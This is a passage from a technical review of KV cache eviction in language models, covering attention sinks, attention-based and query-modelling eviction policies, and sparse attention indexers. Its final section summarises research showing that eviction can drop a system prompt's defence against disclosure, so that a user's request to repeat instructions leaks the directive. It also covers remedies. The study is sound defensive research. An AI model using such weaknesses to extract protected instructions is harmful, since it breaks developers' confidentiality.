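The result depends on how the sink is removed. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) distinguishes scaling down a token's value contribution from removing the token's key, which also redistributes its attention weight to the remaining tokens. In the example, setting the sink's value to zero leaves the output unchanged, while evicting the sink makes the output five times as large.

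A token can therefore be important in two ways. It is informationally important if replacing it with a different token would change the output, and structurally important if the head needs a token in that position, any token, to absorb attention weight. In the Llama-2-13B test, replacing the book's first tokens with line breaks showed that their importance was almost entirely structural. Eviction alone can't distinguish the two kinds of importance, because it removes both the token's content and the place to put the weight.

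In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head changes the current token's vector a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the start token.

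Sinks have short value vectors, so VATP has to keep the first few tokens regardless of their score. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* finds two sinks in most heads of LLaMA-2-7B-chat from layer 3 on: the first token and, often, the first full stop or line break. Keeping the first few tokens protects the second sink only if it is among them.

### How many heavy hitters are sinks?

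H2O needs no special rule to keep sinks, because their large accumulated scores keep them in the cache. Zhang and colleagues found many heavy hitters at the beginning of sentences. No published count separates sinks and punctuation from other heavy hitters, but attention measurements allow a rough estimate.

Sinks receive the largest share of attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) that the first token alone received 46.7% of the attention in a model with 15 billion parameters. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, which defines sinks more broadly, they received 60%.

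They are a smaller part by number. With a 20% budget and a text of 2,048 tokens, as in Oskin's windows, H2O has about 205 slots for heavy hitters. Two sinks per head, as in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, would fill 1% of these slots. If all of the first 64 positions, which Oskin counts as sinks, were heavy hitters, they would fill 31%. A novel with a newline every 50 tokens would add about 40 candidates, bringing the total to about half the slots. Sinks and newlines could therefore make up anywhere from 1% to 50% of heavy hitters, and commas and full stops would add to that share.

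With a cache of only 128 tokens, H2O scores much higher on LongBench than StreamingLLM, which suggests that many of its heavy hitters come after the first 64 positions. H2O has 64 slots for heavy hitters at this cache size, and if the first 64 positions filled them all, it would keep nearly the same tokens as StreamingLLM.

### How a sink forms

An attention sink needs a key that matches most queries. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value are both unusually short vectors. The key still matches the queries of later tokens because it points in nearly the same direction as they do, and a dot product depends on angle as well as length. The key therefore acts as a constant bias in favour of the first token.

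In most current models, this key arises from massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in a few entries of a token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the process in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), mainly in Llama and Qwen models:

1. In an early layer, the part of the network that processes each token separately adds huge values to a few entries of the first token's vector.
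2. These values persist through the middle layers, because each layer only adds to the vector and the later additions are far smaller.
3. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. The huge entries dominate the result, and the others shrink to almost nothing.
4. The head computes the token's key and value from this rescaled vector, which is nearly the same for every text. Heads can therefore learn queries that match it.
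5. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers add large values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

The third step explains why the token's content matters so little. The vectors (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −4, 5) represent two different tokens, but after rescaling both are about (1.73, 0, 0).

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention step is the same calculation in every text. This calculation pushes the token's vector in the direction that triggers massive activations. Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary first, and in every model they tested, at least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations. Full stops and newlines can become sinks in a similar way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

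An experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B supports this account but shows it is incomplete. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes changing a single entry in the first token's vector just before the massive activations appear. Making that entry negative enough eliminated the massive activations and reduced the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to 0.46. The first token was still a strong sink, so something else must also attract attention to it.

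### What in training produces sinks

Sun and colleagues repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, changing one setting each time. The table shows some of the results. The sink ratio is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Version | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
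| Extra rescaling after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Rescaling each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Keys with 8 entries instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Two changes to the rescaling step removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks, so massive activations can produce a sink but aren't required for one. Few sinks formed when the keys had very few entries. Sun and colleagues infer that a head needs enough entries in its keys to separate the sink from all other tokens.

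For the last row, Sun and colleagues trained the model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. Most sinks disappeared, although perplexity stayed the same. They conclude that sinks let heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next one.

Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit. Each attention step replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens, and after many layers the vectors may become too similar to carry distinct information, which they call over-mixing. Attention to a sink reduces over-mixing because little of the other tokens' information enters the average. If every head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink whose value vector is near zero, only 0.2 is left for the other tokens, and a change that passes through three attention steps is weighted by at most 0.2³ = 0.008.

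To test this, Barbero and colleagues replaced one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further without the start token. But Gemma may never have been trained on input without that token, so the wider spread could be part of a general breakdown. They also trained small models with a start token always in first place, and removing it from the input raised one model's prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from 15 to about 1,900).

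They also predict that larger models need more sinks, because information mixes over more layers and heads. In Llama 3.1, the first token gets an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of heads at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. This fits the prediction, but better training could also explain it. Sun and colleagues found that doubling the amount of training text raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% in a model of the same size.

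The two groups disagree about how training context length affects sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128 tokens at a time and more as the context grew, as over-mixing predicts. Sun and colleagues found similar sink ratios at maximum lengths of 256 tokens (42.1%) and 4,096 tokens (46.0%). The two groups' models differ greatly in size, which may explain some of the difference. But training only on predictions with long contexts removed most sinks, which should not have happened if long contexts alone created the need for them.

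### Models without sinks

If sinks serve to reduce a head's output, a model with another way to reduce it shouldn't need them. Qiu and colleagues tested this with gated attention. Their model multiplies each entry of each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's vector. In the earlier example, a gate of 0.2 would reduce an average value of 1 to 0.2, the same output as with the sink, without any weight on the first token.

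When Qiu and colleagues added gates to attention, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. Most gates were close to zero, with an average of 0.12. When the researchers restricted the gates to between 0.5 and 1, so that they could no longer close, the first token again received 45.1% of attention. This is strong evidence that attention sinks serve to switch off a head's output.

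The gate also has to depend on the current token. A gate on the value vectors, which depends only on the earlier token, left 29.7% of the attention on the first token. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, gates computed from the current token's vector reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%, while fixed gates left it above 41%. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with only about a million parameters.

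Sinks do not seem to make a model use context less within the length it was trained for. At 32,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.77 on RULER and their ungated model scored 79.50. After they extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the extension disrupted the sinks the ungated model relied on.

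Other designs keep a sink but make it a fixed part of the model. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a learned token at the start of every text. With that token and a window of recent tokens, the model's perplexity was 18.01, and adding more initial tokens did not improve it. Without the token, perplexity was 1,235. In an ordinary model of the same size, perplexity rose only from 18.05 with four initial tokens to 27.87 with none. The learned token therefore made the model depend much more on a sink, but confined that dependence to one known place.

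GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a learned number for each attention head. The softmax treats this number as if it were another token's score, so it takes up some of the attention weight, but it has no value vector. Because the number is part of the model and not the cache, no eviction policy can remove it.

### Eviction when sinks are weak

Without a strong sink, losing the first token should matter much less. Evicting a first token with a weight of 0.467 increases the other weights by 88%, compared with only 5% if its weight is 0.048. Attention should also look less sparse by Zhang and colleagues' measure, which counts weights below a threshold as zero, because a sink raises that threshold.

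Li, in *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (2026), avoided rescaling by training small models in which each attention weight is independent and the weights need not sum to 1. Removing a token therefore leaves the other weights unchanged. With a learned eviction policy, these models could delete cache entries with almost no increase in perplexity, and they performed better with this policy than with H2O at the same cache size. With a full cache, however, they predicted text worse than ordinary models.

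Park, Choi and Lee compared policies on larger models in *ValueDiff* (2026). They measured sinks by the share of heads that give the first token a weight above 0.3. That share was 86–90% in Llama 3 models and close to zero in GPT-OSS-20B and the Qwen3.5 models, which use gated attention. They did not test H2O, but they tested two other policies that rank tokens by attention, SnapKV and TOVA. TOVA ranks them by attention from the latest query. The table shows the percentage of the full cache's RULER score that each policy kept, with 2,048 cached tokens and texts of 8,192 tokens.

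| Model | Sinks | StreamingLLM | TOVA | SnapKV | FastCAOTE | ValueDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong | 40.1 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 78.8 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | strong | 40.2 | 59.7 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | weak | 42.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | weak | 42.9 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 66.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weak | 39.3 | 54.2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 91.3 |

TOVA did worse on all three models with weak sinks, and on the Qwen3.5 models it did no better than StreamingLLM. SnapKV had mixed results, with its best score on GPT-OSS-20B and its worst on Qwen3.5-4B. Attention can therefore still be useful for choosing tokens when sinks are weak, though weak sinks may make some ways of using it less reliable.

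ValueDiff, the policy that Park and colleagues propose, keeps the tokens whose value vectors are furthest from the average of all cached values, and ignores attention. For a head that divides its attention evenly, this distance measures how much deleting the token changes the output, because the output is then the average value. FastCAOTE multiplies the same distance by a factor that grows with the token's attention weight. Including attention lowered the result on every model in the table, by 9 to 17 points on the Llama models and by 16 to 30 on the others.

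The test may account for as much of the gap as the sinks do. Park and colleagues evicted tokens after every 128 tokens of the prompt, before the model had read the rest. FastCAOTE, TOVA and SnapKV therefore had to score each token using attention from queries that came before the text where the model might need it.

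## Does past attention predict which tokens will be needed later?

Ranking tokens by the attention they have already received makes sense only if the tokens that matter to earlier queries also matter to later ones. In *Scissorhands*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023) called this assumption the persistence of importance. In their strict version, only tokens that had a substantial influence at an earlier step can have a significant influence at a later one. H2O depends on the same assumption, because it permanently evicts tokens that have received little attention so far.

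### How often attention returns to the same tokens

To test the hypothesis, Zichang Liu and colleagues called a token pivotal for a query if its attention weight was above 1/*t*, where *t* is the query's position in the text. Each token would get roughly this weight if attention were split evenly. They divided each text in half and found the first-half tokens that were pivotal for at least one query in the second half. The persistence ratio is the share of these tokens that had also been pivotal for at least one query in the first half. In OPT models, it was over 95% in most layers, though it dipped in the later ones.

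Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and 40 of the first 100 are pivotal for some query in the first half. If 20 of the first 100 are pivotal for queries in the second half, and 19 of those 20 were among the original 40, the ratio is 19 out of 20, or 95%. If the 20 were chosen at random from the first 100, the ratio would be about 40%. Zichang Liu and colleagues report that the set of tokens pivotal in the first half was much smaller than the half itself, so the high ratio is evidence that attention tends to return to the same tokens.

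An eviction policy with room for only 20 of the 40 tokens has to choose among them, and the ratio doesn't show whether the 20 most-attended tokens are the right ones to keep. The ratio also counts all tokens equally, even though the one newly pivotal token in the example could be the answer to a question. And because the definition of "pivotal" uses attention weights, the test measures whether attention persists. It tells us about influence only if the tokens that receive more attention also have more effect on the output.

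Zichang Liu and colleagues also use a simplified model with one layer and one head to explain persistence theoretically. When the head attends strongly to a token, its output moves towards that token's value. The rest of the layer changes the output little, so the next token's vector resembles that output. If the trained matrices turn that vector into a query that matches the same token's key, the head attends to the token again. The argument covers only consecutive steps, and only tokens for which the matrices produce this match.

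The policy they built on the hypothesis counts how many recent queries gave each token less than the average weight, and evicts the tokens with the highest counts. They report that it reduced the cache up to fivefold without loss of quality. Like H2O, it would keep the comma from the earlier example and evict the phone-number digit. In a text of 10,000 tokens the average weight is 0.0001, so a comma that gets 0.001 from every query is always above average, while the digit is above average only once.

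Zhang and colleagues have their own evidence for persistence. H2O performed as well with past attention alone as with a total that included future attention. But this comparison may be a weak test of persistence, because in most of their tasks the model only chooses between fixed answers, so few queries come after the prompt. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the total attention over all 1,010 queries is almost the same as the total over the first 1,000.

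### When the question comes after the document

Past attention most clearly fails to predict which tokens will be needed when a later question makes an unremarkable detail important. Suppose a user uploads a staff handbook of 10,000 tokens that mentions the night porter's phone number once. As the model processes the rest of the handbook, its queries give the digits little attention, so the digits' accumulated scores stay low. If the cache policy evicts the digits at the end of the handbook and the user then asks for the number, the model can no longer attend to them.

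*SnapKV* (2024) helps if the question is at the end of the prompt. It scores the earlier tokens only by the attention they get from the last few dozen queries, which in this example would be those of "What is the night porter's number?". It then raises the scores of tokens next to a high-scoring one, which helps keep the other digits if the question's queries attend mainly to the first. It also keeps every token whose query it used.

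Like H2O, SnapKV relies on attention persisting, but only from the end of the prompt into the answer. *SnapKV* reports that the pattern of attention stays consistent during generation. Su and colleagues found that SnapKV's LongBench results fell only slightly with fewer queries, and that consecutive queries are very similar. Their policy, LongFlow, therefore uses only the current query. That similarity is good evidence that the same tokens will be needed for the next query, but weak evidence for a query 500 tokens later, when the model may be writing a different part of the answer.

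SnapKV loses its advantage when it has to evict tokens before the question arrives. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) tested policies this way in *Expected Attention* to avoid favouring methods that depend on knowing the question, and SnapKV's scores fell sharply.

One alternative is to prepare the cache for any question. Akulov and colleagues describe KVzip, which ranks cache entries by how much they help the model reconstruct the whole context. The reduced cache can serve many questions about the same document, but preparing it takes more computation.

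### Modelling future queries

Devoto and colleagues estimate how future queries will be distributed, without trying to guess the question. They observed that the vectors from which a model computes its queries roughly follow a normal distribution, so the queries do too. Their method, Expected Attention, estimates the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ of the queries, which describes how the queries vary around the mean. It adjusts both for the positions of the next 512 tokens. For a key *k* with *d* entries, the expected value of the exponential in the softmax is then

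exp(*μ*·*k* / √*d* + *k*ᵀΣ*k* / 2*d*).

The first term is larger when the key matches the average query, and the second is larger when queries vary a lot along the key's direction, because some of them will then match it very well. Suppose token A's scaled dot product is 1 with every query, while token B's averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected exponentials are exp(1) = 2.72 for A and exp(0 + 2²/2) = 7.39 for B. A matches the average query better, but about 2% of queries have a dot product above 4 with B, which gives an exponential above 54. A token that only a few queries match strongly can therefore rank above one that gets a little attention from all of them.

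Expected Attention divides each result by the total for all tokens, adds a small constant, and multiplies by the length of the token's value vector. It then evicts the tokens with the lowest scores. The table compares its RULER scores on 4,000-token texts with those of two policies that rank tokens by attention from actual queries, again without knowledge of the question. Both models scored 95.3 with the full cache.

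| Policy | Qwen3-8B, 50% removed | Qwen3-8B, 90% removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 50% removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Attention | 94.7 | 65.4 | 92.2 | 30.6 |
| TOVA | 77.6 | 24.7 | 76.2 | 37.5 |
| SnapKV | 55.7 | 19.2 | 81.8 | 43.4 |

With half the cache removed, Expected Attention loses very little on either model. With 90% removed, it is well ahead on Qwen but does worst on Llama. KeyDiff, a policy that compares keys with each other and uses no queries, scored 61.1 on Llama at 90% removal. Expected Attention also gives some heads more space than others and accounts for value vectors, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling queries.

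The method still depends on future queries coming from much the same distribution as past ones, though they need not attend to the same tokens. During decoding, it estimates that distribution from the vectors of the last 128 tokens.

### Drafting the answer first

A model can also approximate its future queries by drafting an answer. Bilal and colleagues describe LAQ, which writes a short draft, scores the prompt tokens by the draft's queries, and discards the draft before writing the real answer. A variant, LAQ++, also uses the queries from the end of the prompt.

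Bilal and colleagues' own policy, LORE-KV, samples several drafts because the model could answer in more than one way. If the prompt asks which of two hotels is cheaper, one draft may start with the price of the first hotel and another with the name of the second. Each draft needs a different passage, and averaging over both drafts gives each passage some weight. LORE-KV can also give more weight to drafts that seem more reliable, but this made almost no difference.

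The drafts made a large difference. With 128 cached tokens per head, Mistral-7B averaged 35.87 on LongBench when LORE-KV used only queries from the end of the prompt, 39.81 with one draft, and 40.28 with several. The full cache averaged 42.51. The drafts changed only about 20% of the kept tokens, or about 26 per head, but recovered two thirds of the points lost by shrinking the cache. One draft provided 89% of that gain.

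However, the version with only prompt queries is a weak baseline. AnDPro, which also uses queries from the end of the prompt, averaged 38.96 at the same budget, only about 1.3 points below LORE-KV with several drafts.

Bilal and colleagues also improved the average by using longer drafts. With four drafts, it rose from 38.96 to 40.34 when they lengthened each one from 2 tokens to 16. The first two words of an answer are often generic, which could explain why their queries are less useful for predicting which tokens the answer will need.

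Bilal and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the queries used for scoring and those the model computes when it answers. They measured how well each set of queries covers the real future ones, with higher numbers for better coverage. Coverage was 0.785 for the end of the prompt, 0.786 for one draft, 0.802 for two drafts and 0.811 for eight. One draft provides most of the gain in accuracy with almost no gain in coverage, so this measure misses much of what makes drafts useful. Comparing individual prompts gives better evidence. LORE-KV helped more on prompts where the end of the prompt was a poor match for the later queries, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57 on one measure of benefit and just over 0.5 on another.

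LORE-KV's advantage over AnDPro also grew with the length of the text. On RULER with Llama-3.1-8B and 128 cached tokens, it led by 3.25 points at 16K tokens, 8.13 at 64K and 11.65 at 128K. The lead almost disappeared with larger caches, presumably because they have room for the right tokens even if the ranking is poor.

Because of drafting, LORE-KV took 1.46 to 2.77 times as long per request as AnDPro. It also needs the full cache until the drafts are finished, so it saves memory only while the model writes the real answer. A draft can show only which tokens are needed for what the prompt asks. If the staff handbook arrives without a question, the model might draft a summary, which wouldn't need the porter's number.

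### Models that reason at length

A reasoning model generates thousands of tokens, so a cache policy has to keep predicting which tokens later steps will need. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *R-KV* that such models repeat themselves a great deal. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models' outputs were 8 to 14 times as long as the reference solutions, and words and word pairs recurred 5 to 7 times as often. In one example, a model worked out that 10% of 30 pupils is 3 and then rechecked it 13 times.

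Repetition distorts attention scores because a repeated passage attends strongly to its earlier copies. In the example with the pupils, SnapKV filled much of its cache with copies of the same conclusion. Each copy had received a lot of attention, but one copy makes the others largely unnecessary. A policy that scores each token separately can't account for this redundancy.

R-KV therefore subtracts a penalty for redundancy:

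score = 0.1 × importance − 0.9 × redundancy.

R-KV evicts tokens after every 128 new ones, based on their importance and redundancy. Importance is the attention a token receives from the last 8 queries, smoothed over neighbouring tokens. Redundancy depends on how closely a token's key resembles the other keys in the cache, except for its most recent near-copies. A softmax turns these similarities into shares that sum to 1.

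The softmax makes R-KV's redundancy penalties small, even though the coefficients give redundancy more weight than importance. Suppose 500 tokens have an average similarity of 0.8 to the others and 500 have 0.2. Their redundancy shares are about 0.0013 and 0.0007, so after multiplying by 0.9 the penalties differ by only 0.0005. A difference in importance of 0.005 is enough to offset this gap. In this case, R-KV keeps tokens with large attention weights whether or not they are repeated, and redundancy decides only between tokens with similar attention.

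Cai and colleagues report that R-KV matched the full cache on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with 10% of the cache for one model and 25% for another. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it needed 34% and 54%. These percentages are higher partly because the answers are shorter, so the same number of tokens is a larger share of the full cache. *SkipKV* (2025) reports that R-KV often removes numbers from important calculation steps. It also reports that, at every cache size tested, models using R-KV wrote longer answers, which offset some of the saving.

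When a model generates these outputs, tokens can also regain attention after losing it for many steps. *LazyEviction* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in the conditions stated in a problem and in intermediate results that the model checks later. For each token, the paper records the longest gap between two steps at which the token's weight exceeded a low threshold, such as 0.0001. Over 90% of tokens had a gap of more than one step, but that criterion is very weak, because an even split of attention across a cache of 2,000 tokens would already give each token five times the threshold. The length of the gaps is more informative. When a Qwen model solved MATH-500 problems, with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had a longest gap of less than 175 steps.

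The LazyEviction policy waits a set number of steps between evictions and compares the time since a token last received attention with that token's longest earlier gap. Suppose two tokens have had no attention for 50 steps. If the first has had a gap of 100 steps before, a gap of 50 is normal for it, and it scores e^(−50/100) + 1/100 = 0.62. If the second has never had a gap of more than 10, it scores e^(−50/10) + 1/10 = 0.11, and the policy evicts it first. H2O would rank them by the total attention each has received and might evict the first token instead.

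With half the cache, a Llama-based reasoning model scored 72.7% on GSM8K with LazyEviction and 62.2% with H2O, compared with 74.7% for the full cache. On a Qwen-based model, the two policies were less than a percentage point apart, so attention that returns to a token after a gap doesn't reduce H2O's accuracy equally in every model. LazyEviction relies on gaps it has already recorded, so it can't identify a token that receives attention once and becomes important again 3,000 steps later.

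Minghui Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about past attention in *Hold Onto That Thought*, which compares cache policies on reasoning models. On GSM8K, they counted the critical tokens, such as names and quantities, still in the cache at the end of the answer. Reasoning models retained more than ordinary models. They infer that critical tokens keep receiving high attention throughout the reasoning, which makes accumulated attention the best guide of those they tested. This is compatible with attention that comes and goes, because a token that regains attention often enough will still have a high total.

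### Random eviction as a test

If past attention predicts which tokens a reasoning model will need, a policy that uses it to choose which tokens to keep should do better than one that chooses at random. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Attention* on four models and six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. Their policy always keeps the prompt and evicts other tokens at random, separately in each head. It did about as well as the strongest of four policies that score tokens. In the main comparison, on three of the models, it was significantly better in 31 of 60 cases and significantly worse in one.

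Much of the difference between policies came from whether they kept the prompt. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, when the cache keeps 1,024 tokens per head. With the full cache, the model scored 93.9%.

| Policy | As designed, or without protecting the prompt | With the whole prompt kept |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Recent tokens only | 24.6 | 84.3 |
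| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 |

When the prompt isn't protected, random eviction does far worse than SnapKV or R-KV, so the scores these methods give tokens contain useful information. But most of that information seems to be that the prompt matters, and a simple rule to keep the prompt can capture that. Heng Wang and colleagues argue that random eviction did poorly in earlier comparisons, including *Hold Onto That Thought*, because it discarded prompt tokens.

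One explanation for the success of random eviction is that the cache is redundant in two ways: the model restates information it is still using, and each key-value head stores its own copy of every token. To test the second, researchers inserted a fact into a reasoning text, evicted it from all but certain heads, and asked for it 1,536 tokens later. Qwen3-4B, which has eight key-value heads per layer, recalled the fact in 3% of trials when only the best single head kept it, 60% with two heads, 83% with three and 99% with all eight.

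The policies differ much more on a fact that the text states only once. Heng Wang and colleagues gave a model a passcode and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. The model recalled it in 84% of trials with R-KV, 0.4% with SnapKV, which relies on past attention, and none with random eviction. Recall was only 1.6% with TriAttention, which predicts future attention from each head's typical queries, although it was the strongest scoring policy on the reasoning problems. R-KV probably succeeded because a passcode's key is unlike the others, so the key gets a low redundancy penalty.

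### Choosing tokens again for each query

A system that keeps the whole cache doesn't need to predict which tokens will be needed later, because it can choose a few tokens for the current query and different ones at the next step. Quest, one such method, selects whole chunks of neighbouring tokens. *Compressing KV Cache for Long-Context LLM Inference with Inter-Layer Attention Similarity* (2024) ran it with a budget of 4,096 tokens per query, or 256 chunks of 16. If a user asks about the night porter on page 40, Quest can still select the chunk from page 2.

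The disadvantage is that the cache keeps growing. Haoyue Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these systems store it in the computer's main memory, but then have to move the selected parts to the GPU, which takes time.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built selection per query into the model itself. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, added a small component called the lightning indexer to an existing model. At each layer, it gives every earlier token *s* a score for the current token *t*:

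*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · max(0, *q*ⱼ·*k*ₛ).

The indexer has a few heads of its own. Each computes a query *q*ⱼ and a weight *w*ⱼ from the current token, and all of them share one short key *k*ₛ per earlier token. An earlier token's score is the weighted sum of the dot products between its key and the queries, with negative dot products counted as zero. The layer's main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128K-token context.

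DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the model's own attention, in two stages:

1. The model kept using full attention, and training changed only the indexer. For each query, DeepSeek added up the attention weights of all the heads in a layer and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. Training then reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these totals and the softmax of the indexer's scores. This stage used 2.1 billion tokens.
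2. The model switched to using only the 2,048 selected tokens, and all its parameters could change. The main model learned to predict text, while the indexer kept learning to match the attention among the selected tokens. This stage used 944 billion tokens.

Attention therefore still measures which tokens are needed, but the relevant attention is the current query's. The first stage matters because an untrained indexer would select tokens more or less at random. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gives this reason for a similar warm-up in another developer's design. That design also always includes the block of text around the current token, much as H2O always keeps a recent window.

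An indexer can closely match the overall distribution and still select the wrong tokens. If the tokens ranked 2,040th and 2,060th both have tiny weights, swapping them hardly changes the divergence but changes which one the model can use. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) therefore adds a second training objective, which rewards putting the top 2,048 tokens in the right order. It applies this to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, two models whose indexers select 2,048 tokens.

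DeepSeek-AI found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous model, which used full attention. The new model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, and did better on several measures of a test that uses long stories. This is strong evidence that 2,048 tokens per layer are enough for one step, even in a context of 128K tokens. But the model had adapted during training on 944 billion tokens, so an unmodified model may need more than 2,048 per layer. Each layer also makes its own selection, so the model can draw on more than 2,048 different tokens at each step.

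This saves computation because, at a context length of 128K, the main attention compares each query with 64 times fewer tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) notes, however, that the indexer still scores every earlier token at every layer. All tokens stay in memory, so the next query can select a different 2,048. The results therefore support H2O's claim that each query needs few tokens, but they do not depend on successive queries needing the same ones.

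## What behaviour changes when low-scoring tokens are dropped?

A model can keep a good average score on a reduced cache and still stop following one particular instruction. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction policies (H2O, SnapKV, TOVA, StreamingLLM and KNorm) for this problem on two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Their compression ratio is the share of the cache that a policy removes, so at a ratio of 0.7 the model keeps 30% of the tokens.

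### Some instructions fail before others

The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required language or a minimum length. Each of the 541 prompts contains one or more instructions. Chen and colleagues evicted tokens only from the instructions, then compared how often the model followed each type of instruction with the full cache and with the reduced one.

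Under StreamingLLM, accuracy on different instruction types fell at different rates. In prompts with several instructions, Llama almost always answered in the required language at low compression ratios, but its accuracy on this instruction fell quickly as the ratio rose. Chen and colleagues also ranked the types by accuracy and correlated the rankings before and after eviction. If every type lost the same share of its accuracy, the ranking would stay the same. The correlation fell at lower compression ratios in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one.

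A difficult instruction can fail early whether the prompt contains one instruction or several. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute only part of the difference between these prompts to eviction bias, in which a policy evicts a larger share of one instruction's tokens than of another's. Prompts with several instructions may also differ in other ways, such as length, so counts of evicted tokens are better evidence of bias than the difference in failures.

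Both the policy and the model affected how fast average accuracy fell and how much the ranking of instruction types changed, so testing one policy on one model doesn't reliably predict the results for other combinations.

### Leaked system prompts

Chen and colleagues then studied system prompts, the instructions a developer places at the start of every conversation. Their prompts combined a defence, which told the model not to disclose its instructions and to refuse any request for them, with a directive, which contained the IFEval instructions. The researchers evicted tokens only from the system prompt, before the model read the user's message. The user then either gave the model a task to which the directive applied or asked it to repeat its instructions.

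Leakage was measured by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the directive's words that the reply reproduces in the same order. If the directive has 20 words and the reply contains 15 of them in order, leakage is 0.75.

When the defence came before the directive, the models generally kept following the directive even at very high compression ratios, but they soon stopped obeying the defence. Leakage was minimal at low ratios, rose as the policies evicted more tokens, and fell again at the highest ratios because the models no longer had enough of the directive to repeat it. Low leakage can therefore mean either that a model obeys the defence or that it has lost the text the defence was meant to protect.

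Eviction bias explains much of this pattern. Suppose the defence has 90 tokens, the directive has 30, and the cache has room for 60. Keeping half of each would leave 45 and 15 tokens. A biased policy might keep 30 of each, which preserves the whole directive but only a third of the defence. StreamingLLM and SnapKV showed the strongest bias and were the most likely to leak. Both favour the second instruction because StreamingLLM keeps the latest tokens and SnapKV scores tokens using queries from the end of the prompt.

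H2O also favoured the later instruction, probably because this study's version ranks tokens by their average attention per query. Zhang and colleagues' original H2O ranks them by summed attention, which favours early tokens, so its results may differ.

KNorm evicted tokens from the two parts at nearly equal rates, but the models still followed instructions poorly and leaked. Equal eviction rates do not help if a policy keeps the wrong tokens within each part.

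When Chen and colleagues put the directive first, the models very quickly became worse at following it. The pattern didn't reverse completely, because TOVA tended to retain the defence in either position. Chen and colleagues speculate that the defence's forceful commands attract attention wherever they appear.

### Two remedies

The first remedy, a whitelist, reserves slots for 13 of the defence's 56 words, which cover the command not to disclose the instructions and the exact wording of the refusal. The compression ratio stays the same, so the policy evicts other tokens instead. The second, fair eviction, keeps the same share of each part, which gives 45 and 15 tokens in the example above.

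Chen and colleagues measured each remedy's improvement as the average of its gain in directive accuracy and its reduction in leakage. If leakage falls by 0.45 and accuracy falls by 0.05, the improvement is 0.20. The table shows average improvements for compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Policy | Whitelist, Llama | Whitelist, Qwen | Fair eviction, Llama | Fair eviction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
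| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| KNorm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

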